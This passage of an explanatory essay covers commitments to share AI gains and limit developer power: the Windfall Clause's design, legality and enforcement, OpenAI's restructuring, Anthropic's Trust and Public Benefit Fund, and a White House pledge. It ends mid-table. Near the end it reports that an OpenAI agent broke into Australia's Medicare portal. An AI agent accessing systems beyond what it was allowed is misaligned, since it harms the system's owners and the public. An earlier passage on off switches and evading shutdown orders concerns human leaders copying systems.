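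A single project could tightly limit access, but a government that controlled it could secretly vaccinate its own population and then threaten everyone else with a biological weapon. A coalition of democracies could make this harder by requiring several members to approve sensitive work. Excluded countries would still have a reason to build their own version, perhaps with worse security.

Publishing the tool's weights would be the most dangerous choice, since nobody could recall them. Forethought's proposal to make a leader sell slightly older models to rivals would have a similar problem if those models already had the dangerous ability. Buterin's programme does not require publishing the weights, because a tool that helps attackers more than defenders fails its test. The programme would be better focused on clean indoor air, which slows many airborne diseases regardless of who designed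 them and is of little use to an attacker.

A halt to superintelligence might not cover a specialised biology model, which could be dangerous without being superintelligent. A broader halt would prevent people from building the model, but would also delay vaccines.

### What few should control and what many should control

Only a few people should hold this tool's weights or use it without restrictions. Many laboratories could still send it requests for screening, and factories in many countries could make the vaccines. The people who run the tool should not have the final say over who may use it, or they could refuse help to their critics and rivals. Scientists and governments outside the project could hear appeals.

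For much of frontier AI, it would work well to keep the weights in a few secure places and give many people access to the finished services. Secure storage makes the weights harder to steal, while wide access spreads the benefits and lets outsiders find faults. The public also needs to know roughly what the best systems can do, even if the details of how to build them stay secret.

The number of people who must agree should depend on the decision. Any one of several independent bodies could have the power to stop a dangerous training run, because stopping by mistake usually does less harm than continuing by mistake. Several bodies should have to agree to the use of force. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is having too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch. Too many vetoes could leave a country unable to respond to an attack,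 so this arrangement would need clear rules for emergencies.

An off switch is useful only if the people it restrains cannot disconnect it. If one organisation owned the chips, held the weights and employed all the engineers, its leaders could copy the system to another data centre and ignore any order to shut it down. This would be much harder if other organisations owned the data centres and could each cut off the power.

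## Why promise in advance to share the gains, and can the promise bind?

Spreading control over AI, through outside data centres or several off switches, does not determine who gets the money it earns. Each developer has a selfish reason to agree to share the winnings while no one knows who will win, but the winner will then have a selfish reason to break the agreement.

### A promise as insurance

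Suppose two equally matched rivals each own 1 unit of wealth and compete for a prize of 10,000. If they agree beforehand to split the prize, each ends up with 5,001. If they don't, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,001 or 1, which also averages 5,001.

Most people would still prefer to split, because extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. The gamble then has an average utility of ½ ln(10,001) + ½ ln(1), or about 4.6. A guaranteed wealth of about 100 has the same utility, and splitting the prize leaves each rival with about 50 times that amount. The rivals could give 98% of the prize to the rest of the world, split the remaining 200, and still do slightly better than by gambling.

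The agreement becomes less attractive to a rival as it pulls ahead. A rival with a 90% chance of winning values the gamble at about 3,980, so it would still accept an equal split worth 5,000. Once its chance passes 92%, it would rather compete. After it has won, sharing means giving up 5,000.

Companies may not be this cautious. Their shareholders can insure themselves by owning shares in both rivals. A board that cares only about expected profit has no preference between the split and the gamble, so it would not give away 98% of the prize.

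The argument also fails if the rivals want rank or control. Someone who wants to be richer than everyone else would rather take a chance at the whole prize than accept half of it. Rivals who want control cannot split it as they could split money, because only one of them can have the final say over the same army.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for such a promise is the Windfall Clause. According to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, the original idea was Bostrom's. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) works out how it might operate. A firm would sign a contract with one or more organisations that would distribute the money. Its annual payment would depend on its profit before income tax as a share of world output, with 1% as a rough threshold for a windfall. The table shows the paper's illustrative rates, which work like tax bands. The last column is calculated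 from the other two.

| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the firm gives away | Share of total profit given away by a firm at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

Suppose a firm made a profit equal to 2% of world output in 2026, or about $2.53 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $126 billion, 1% of the next $1.14 trillion ($11 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1.26 trillion ($253 billion). In total, it would owe $264 billion, just over 10% of its profit.

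The payments rise smoothly, so a firm never gains by keeping its profit just below a threshold. The small payments in the second band let everyone practise while little is at stake. They would also help show a court that the firm meant the contract to be binding.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company that earned enough to owe anything under such a promise, the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Nvidia has since reached that level. Four quarters like its latest would bring it $261 billion in profit after tax, about 0.2% of world output. If it had signed the promise, it would owe at least $1.3 billion a year at that rate.

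If the firm's profit equalled 10% of world output, it would give away about $2.3 trillion a year and still keep more than $10 trillion. The payment would be roughly $275 for each person on Earth, which would help a great deal in the poorest countries but could not replace a lost salary in a rich one.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients: a fund whose experts would pay for the projects that most improved human welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a body that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. Any of these might control hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so they would need checks. For example, several managers from different countries might have to approve each grant, and an outside party could be allowed to sue managers who misused the money.

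### Is the clause legal, and what would it cost?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company could legally promise to give away billions under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors must act in the company's interests, but Delaware courts usually defer to their business decisions. The courts do expect charitable gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, which is 10% of a company's taxable income.

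A windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when it was a small company. He made over $5.3 billion before tax by exercising them in 2012 and 2013, but that did not make the original award excessive. A shareholder who objected to the clause would also normally have only three years after signing to sue. But this would be a new kind of contract, so a court might still disagree.

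The Windfall Clause estimates the expected cost of the promise for a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If the firm succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. Because success was unlikely and far away, the estimated cost in 2019 is only $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This estimate reduces the value of each payment by 10% for every year of delay. The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.1 billion.

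In return, the firm might immediately gain goodwill, recruit researchers more easily and face less risk that a government would seize its assets.

If the firm instead had a 20% chance of the same profits, starting in five years, the promise would cost about $576 billion by the same formula, nearly 900 times as much. Its directors would find it much harder to call that a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore considered early signing important. Anthropic's share price already reflects hopes of very large profits, so the cheapest time for it to sign has probably passed.

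### Would competitors sign, and would it make them safer?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack use the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to calculate when firms would sign a windfall clause and how much safer it would make the race. In the model's simplest case, two firms that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster settle on a safety level of 50% without a clause, with an expected score of 0.25 out of 1.

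Bova and colleagues add the share of the prize that the winner must give away and a number, called donation enmity, for how much the firms dislike the gift. At 0, a firm values the gift as highly as keeping the money, and at 1, it considers the gift as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the winner must give away two-thirds of the prize and donation enmity is 0.5. If nothing goes wrong, the winner scores 1/3 for the money it keeps and 1/3 for the good its gift does, and the loser also scores 1/3 for the gift. Winning is then worth 1/3 of a point more than losing, compared with a full point more without the clause.

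If one firm cut its safety level from 100% to 99%, it would gain about 0.0033 points from its better chance of winning and lose the same amount from the extra danger, so it would have no reason to do so. Both firms stay at 100%, and their expected scores double to 0.5 even though the winner gives away most of the prize.

Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from signing the clause when a race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors. If the clause removes the danger entirely, firms will agree even to a gift they rather dislike making. But a firm might prefer to stay out while its rivals sign. To prevent this, the clause could take effect only when every competitor has signed.

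The model gives weaker support to the claim that firms would rarely want to leave once they knew who was ahead. A leader with a close rival benefits from the clause because it can then be more careful. A leader that is far enough ahead would be fully safe anyway, so it only loses from the clause. In Bova and colleagues' main example, which has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ (the importance of skill) of 2, the leader is that far ahead 56% of the time. A firm with such a lead is also the most likely to gain power that nobody can check.

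Bova and colleagues also assume in their model that the winner pays. They recognise that a firm with a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but they leave that problem to whoever designs the clause.

### Why the winner might not pay

A plan is time-inconsistent if the person who makes it will later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. An agreement to share a prize is time-inconsistent because each rival wants the agreement as insurance while it might still lose, but the winner no longer needs that insurance.

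Political rulers face the same problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, explained that bad institutions often survive because people cannot trust an elite's promise to reform them, since the elite would have a reason to break it later.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why 19th-century elites gave poorer men the vote, although higher taxes were likely to follow. In the paper's model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The elite can calm them with payments in those years, but will stop paying when the threat passes.

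For example, suppose the elite pay each poor person 100 in years when revolution threatens and nothing in other years, while a successful revolution would give each poor person 40 every year. If revolution threatens one year in ten, the payments average 10 a year, so the poor do better by revolting while they can. If the poor get the vote instead of payments, they can set taxes themselves every year and don't need to trust the elite.

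If threats occur in nine years out of ten, the payments average 90 and the elite can keep political power. Frequent threats therefore make a promise more credible. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the income Gini coefficient fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. This fits the theory, but other causes may have contributed. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that elite values changed, that factions within the elite wanted new supporters, and that the middle class pushed for reform. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* adds that the British and Prussian elites also used trade concessions to delay democracy.

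The vote works as a commitment in this model because the elite cannot take it back. They grant it while the poor can still revolt. If AI made revolt permanently impossible before people had secured a share of power, the elite in the model would have no reason to offer them one.

### What changed in England in 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that a ruler can make a promise credible either by building a reputation for keeping promises or by accepting rules that make breaking them difficult. They say reputation alone has very rarely worked.

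The Stuart kings of England had a poor reputation with lenders. In 1604–05 the Crown used threats to borrow £111,891, nominally for a year, and more than £20,000 was still unpaid in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented wealthy people like those who lent to the government. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. England was at war with France for most of that time, which gave the government more reason to borrow, but lenders also had to be willing to lend.

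Reputation restrains a ruler only while the ruler needs the same people again. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late 13th century, once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. A developer that needs researchers, customers and investors has a reason to keep its word today. It would lose much of that reason if its AI replaced the researchers and its profits, rather than investors, paid for its chips.

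Rulers sometimes protect other people's interests without sharing power. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, models an elite that gives property rights to more people but keeps control, partly because people won't invest if they expect the elite to take the proceeds. This incentive offers little protection if AI and its owners don't need everyone else's investment.

The Windfall Clause gives its recipients a claim to money but almost no power to collect it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm paying in shares should use non-voting shares to avoid legal problems. Judged by the history of 1688, that is a serious weakness. Recipients would depend on the courts to protect their claim, because they could not block a sale of the company's AI as shareholders with enough votes could.

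### Ways to escape the clause

A company could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, but the contract can count the profits of the whole corporate group. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal, since a company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues also think a firm would gain little by selling its AI to a company that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit.

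That last reply assumes that the firm gets a full price. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, which John Bridge wrote as a law student, describes a controlling shareholder who privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder makes the company sell the division cheaply in exchange for shares in the buyer, then passes those shares to the company's existing owners. The owners still profit from the AI, but the buyer owes nothing. To undo the sale, the fund would have to prove what the division was worth and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

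Shareholders might also try to change the promise itself. If it appears only in the company's charter, directors and shareholders can usually amend it. A contract with an outside fund is safer, because neither side can change it alone. But the company could offer the fund a quick settlement worth much less than the full claim, or get its allies appointed to the fund's board. Requiring several independent funds to approve any change would make both tactics harder.

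The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubts that any wording could withstand a company's search for loopholes. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines lawyers spending $10 million to draft a clause, and a company later standing to gain $10 trillion, a million times as much, by escaping it. He could find no court case with such unequal resources. When McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet in 1990, it outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

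At current world output, a company with Leike's example profit of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion under the 2020 schedule, so the ratio would be closer to 200,000 to one. A reader replied to his critique that spending more on lawyers must eventually stop helping. That is probably true in court, but a company with trillions of dollars could also spend money to change the law.

### Would a court make the company pay?

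Bridge worries most about what a court would order if the company broke the contract. He examined English law, though he thinks other common law countries have similar rules. A court normally awards damages for the loss a breach causes, but it ignores losses that are only "remote speculation", which is how a sceptical judge might see a future windfall. The problem is most serious if the company breaks the contract early, for instance by selling its AI before the profits arrive. If it had already made the profits, Bridge expects the fund could recover what it was owed.

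The windfall therefore needs to look unlikely when directors sign, so that their promise is a reasonable gift, but likely enough in a later lawsuit for the fund to recover damages. Bridge considers stating in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. He thinks a court would probably reject the statement as an unfair penalty. The statement might also help shareholders argue that the original promise was too expensive.

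A court can instead order a company to keep its promise, but it may refuse if damages seem adequate, the fund gave nothing in return, or the order would harm an innocent buyer. Bridge suggests promising a unique class of shares rather than cash, since courts are more willing to order the transfer of things that money cannot replace.

If the remedies for breach are weak, a company could profit by breaking the contract. Suppose it owes $264 billion, thinks it has a 40% chance of avoiding payment, and expects legal costs of $1 billion. Refusing to pay would cost it about $159 billion on average, or $105 billion less than paying. It would pay voluntarily only if refusing would cost it more than that in damage to its reputation.

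The promise is hardest to enforce against a company more powerful than the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such a company might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the fund's legal costs, and giving the fund any AI that would help the company in litigation. Equal access to AI would be valuable, but the company could break that promise too. The fund would be safer if it already had its own copy of the system and the chips to run it.

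### Competition, investment and taxation

Antitrust authorities police deals between competitors, so an agreement among all the leading developers could attract their attention. A promise to give money away does not fix prices, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint charitable efforts can be harmless. But in the model of Bova and colleagues, the clause improves safety by making firms compete less hard, and a challenger could use that against it.

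Antitrust law is also a poor substitute for the clause. In the United States, a company may legally have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices if it did not gain the monopoly through anticompetitive conduct. A developer that gained a monopoly by building the best AI could therefore keep it.

Investors might prefer companies that had not signed, leaving the most generous developers short of money for chips. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm could pay the fund in ordinary shares and sell new investors preferred shares, which have first claim on profits. This would help the firm raise money, but issuing unlimited preferred shares could leave the fund with almost nothing, so the contract would need to cap them.

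Many people would rather have elected governments tax the profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation is often more legitimate and probably easier to enforce, but they argue that governments spend most of their revenue on their own citizens, while the clause could benefit people in countries with no AI companies to tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way in case taxes prove insufficient. Governments could still tax the same profits. The case for the clause is strongest where no fair global tax exists, and the contract could reduce the company's payments if such a tax replaced them.

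### Five questions to ask about a promise

Five questions help in judging a promise to share the gains from AI: who can enforce it, who can change it, what triggers it, how much it transfers, and to whom. The table applies these questions to English government loans after 1688 and to the Windfall Clause.

| Question | English government loans after 1688 | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | Parliament and independent judges | The receiving fund, through the courts |
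| Who can change it? | The Crown, with Parliament's consent | The company and the fund together |
| What triggers it? | The date when payment is due | Annual profit above 0.1% of world output |
| How much does it transfer? | The loan plus interest | From almost nothing to nearly half of profit |
| To whom? | Lenders, whose interests Parliament largely shared | A fund or trust, not yet chosen |

The promise may become harder to enforce after the trigger. A court can probably make a company with $10 billion in profit pay its debts. But if the profit is $10 trillion and judges and police rely on the company's AI, the fund can count only on what it already holds, such as voting shares or chips in its own data centres.

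## What have AI companies promised, and who can enforce it?

Several leading AI developers have promised to share the gains from AI or to limit their own power. Most of them made these promises to humanity as a whole, which cannot sue to enforce them, so it matters who else can enforce each promise and who can change it.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, it said its primary duty was to humanity. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

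Helping a rival would be a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than sharing profits, because OpenAI would have to stop competing. But only OpenAI can decide whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously enough and is close enough to AGI. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, so some rival may already meet the two-year condition, but OpenAI is still competing with all of its rivals. A rival would have little basis to sue, because the Charter is not a contract and left the details to later agreements.

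### What happened to the profit cap

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for compute than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment returned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

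The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025, making it about six times as high after ten years. In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

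Whether this exchange leaves the nonprofit better or worse off depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take out $1 trillion in total.

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
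| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that value the nonprofit loses, and it loses most if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is when the cap would have mattered most.

The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price is over ten times as high after 15 years. The restructuring valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion in 2040. OpenAI called the extra stake "significant" but did not give its size when it announced the change.

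Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong AI companies. This is a weak reason for removing it. If competition keeps profits low, few investors will reach the cap, so it will cost them a lot only if one company dominates after all. OpenAI's need for money was probably a bigger reason. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in 2025, which could have shrunk by half if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

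The cap was part of an agreement that the nonprofit and the company's investors could change together, without a vote from the people it was meant to benefit. A promise like this is likely to last only until keeping it becomes expensive for those who can amend it.

### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

State attorneys general were the outsiders with the most power over the restructuring, because they protect the assets of charities. OpenAI's nonprofit was headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over it. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, which suggests that outside enforcers can influence a company's decisions.

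The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. As conditions for not opposing the restructuring, the attorneys general also required that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

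These powers are stronger than anything in the Charter, but the Foundation is not very independent of the company it controls. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, so dismissing the company's directors would have meant most of the Foundation's board dismissing themselves. The attorneys general are independent, but their offices are small compared with OpenAI and have many other duties. They could also agree to weaker conditions later.

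Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 to enforce the original mission, arguing that they had taken his donations for a charity and used them to build a business. OpenAI replied that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company under his own control and was now trying to slow down a competitor. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before a trial, which she set for spring 2026. OpenAI restructured before the trial date. Even a donor with a good case may therefore be too late to prevent a change, and courts are reluctant to undo one once new investors have relied on it.

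Zuckerman writes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI was preparing in August 2026 to sell shares to the public. New shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake unless it received some of them. The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, so it could keep control of the company while its share of the gains shrank.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

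Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted a further safeguard because this legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits but does not make them answerable to the public.

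Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Even then, a court will usually accept any reasonable decision by well-informed directors who have no conflict of interest.

Anthropic therefore gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of the board. The Trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so a rising share price should not tempt them to put profit first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*,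 lists four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

A fifth seat was empty. Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making appointments. That committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board.

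*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the board approved the release of a dangerous model, the trustees could not stop the release themselves. They could replace the directors they had chosen, but they would have to learn of the danger in time.

The Trust's right to choose a majority of the board is a weak safeguard if the trustees leave a seat empty for months, as they did in 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties, so the three shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the Trust's appointees during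 those months if they had voted together.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that a large enough majority of shareholders could override the Trust, and that Amazon and Google might own many of the shares needed for that majority. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported that changing the Trust's powers in the charter would also require votes from at least 75% of the board.

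By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. But the Trust's founding agreement was not public, and loops presumed that it allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. The terms were still undisclosed when Anthropic was courting investors later that month, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Without those terms, outsiders cannot judge how secure this safeguard is.

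The stock market listing in November changed who might overrule the Trust. The co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and Amazon and Google have none of it. Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve this control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

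Requiring the employees' agreement is a useful check today because the founders would have to persuade thousands of people, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission. But employees also own shares, so they could gain financially from overruling trustees who wanted to slow the company down. The check would weaken further if AI replaced most of the staff, since the founders would need to persuade far fewer people.

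The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, Lichtenberg reports. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the votes of the public shareholders. The Trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share disappears, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly. Anthropic has also planned for someone who does not share its mission gaining control of the Trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose, according to KSL.

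The case of Ben & Jerry's suggests how an owner can get around people appointed to guard a company's mission. The ice cream maker had an independent board to protect its social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. Unilever still dismissed the brand's chief executive after a dispute over political issues, and later spun off its whole ice cream business (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's Trust has more power than that board had, because it elects a majority of the parent company's directors. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, so the trustees would have some warning of a similar move.

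### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

The Trust shares control of Anthropic but does not give anyone money. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it had committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value "above a set baseline". The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, perhaps including workers who lose income because of AI.

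The first 5% consists of 846,840,960 shares without general voting rights. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price would make them worth about $703 billion, even if the board never added more shares.

How much more the board could add depends on how one reads "every 50%". If each step is 50% above the previous one, the first comes when the price reaches 1.5 times the baseline and the second at 2.25 times. A tenfold rise passes five such steps, because the fifth is at about 7.6 times the baseline and the sixth at 11.4 times. If each step is instead half of the original baseline, a tenfold rise (a 900% increase) passes 18 steps.

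| Reading of "every 50%" | Steps passed after a tenfold rise | Stake if each step simply adds 2 points | Stake after allowing for dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the previous step (compounding) | 5 | 15% | 14% |
| Measured from the original baseline | 18 | 41% | 33% |

The last column assumes that at each step the company issues new shares equal to 2% of the existing total, and no others. Each issue slightly reduces the percentage that the fund's older shares represent.

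The registration statement, as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), supports the compounding version. Each step is 50% above "the prior share price milestone", starting from the offer price, so the first is at $124.50 and the second at $186.75. A step counts only if the price closes above its threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. Under this version, the fund could end up with about a seventh of the company after a tenfold rise in the share price, rather than a third.

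That is the most the board may give, and it may give nothing. The Windfall Clause would require a very profitable company to pay, whereas this arrangement leaves any further contribution to the board. Directors would decide whether to dilute shareholders just when the shares had become most valuable.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic also decides who receives the fund's money until its board approves a separate governance structure. The fund may sell its shares or give them away. Anthropic says it chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and it has promised to publish more about the fund's governance. It has also ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

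This flexibility makes the promise weak. Nobody outside Anthropic has a claim on the money, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue the parent that controls it. The Trust is an indirect check because it elects most of the directors who control the fund. Transferring the shares to an independent charity would be far more secure, since Anthropic could not take them back and an attorney general could protect them.

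It is also unclear what happened to the stockholder approval condition. Token Runner found that the registration statement, filed eight days after the announcement, describes the shares as already contributed and does not mention a vote. Whether stockholders voted matters less than who controls the fund, but a vote would have made it harder for them to object later.

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of employees take part in a scheme that matches donations of shares. Together with the new fund, these pledges come to roughly 20% of the company's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, so 80% of their combined holdings would be worth about $112 billion at the offer price.

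These gifts could transfer a great deal of wealth without transferring much control. The founders' special share would keep its 50.1% of the general vote even if they gave away nearly all their other shares. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### SpaceX, Google and Meta

In October 2026, Musk took a more direct approach and gave American children shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Once a child owns the shares, Musk cannot simply take them back, so a completed gift is more secure than a promise from a fund that the donor controls. But the children's holdings are too small and dispersed to give them a practical say in how the company uses its AI. A gift limited to Americans also does nothing for people in countries without an AI industry.

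Google's published promises concern how it uses AI rather than who receives the profits. Its 2018 AI Principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed these commitments in February 2025, and the revised principles contain no pledge to give away part of its profits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Five months later, the Pentagon engaged Google to help build AI into national security work. Google could drop the commitments because it had not made them to any particular party.

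The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, which had bought it in 2014. Google ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind had much less bargaining power after the sale than it would have had before.

Meta's main promise was to share the technology itself. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he objected to a future in which a central authority directs superintelligence and everyone else lives on a share of its output. He wanted people to have their own AI to pursue their goals, but he also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

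Meta cannot take back the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so releasing them is a stronger commitment than any statement about the future. But it can stop releasing new ones at any time, and shareholders could not force it to continue because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. If Meta kept its best models to itself, the older ones would soon be of little help to anyone trying to compete with it.

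### The White House pledge

AI company leaders and President Trump signed their "morally binding" commitment of 29 September 2026 at a White House lunch for about 20 executives and investors. Guests included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai. According to Görgen, the document recommends internal controls while models are in training, a team to prevent AI systems from breaking into other people's computers, and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee.

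Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board, so the people who receive the report also run the company it covers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but did not name any. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but did not specify its members or powers.

The commitment is only "morally binding", so nobody can take a signatory to court for ignoring the recommendations. A company that falsely claimed to follow them might be sued for misleading investors or customers, but it could avoid that risk by saying little. The commitment also doesn't require anyone to transfer money or control, so even full compliance would do little to limit the power of the companies that signed.

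OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a body to set standards for frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It could define how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that companies that were slow to disclose their own incidents would be writing the rules. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

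### The promises compared

| Promise | Who can enforce it? | Who can change it? | What triggers it? | How much does it transfer? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to help a rival | OpenAI | OpenAI | A safer rival coming close to AGI | OpenAI's help | The rival |
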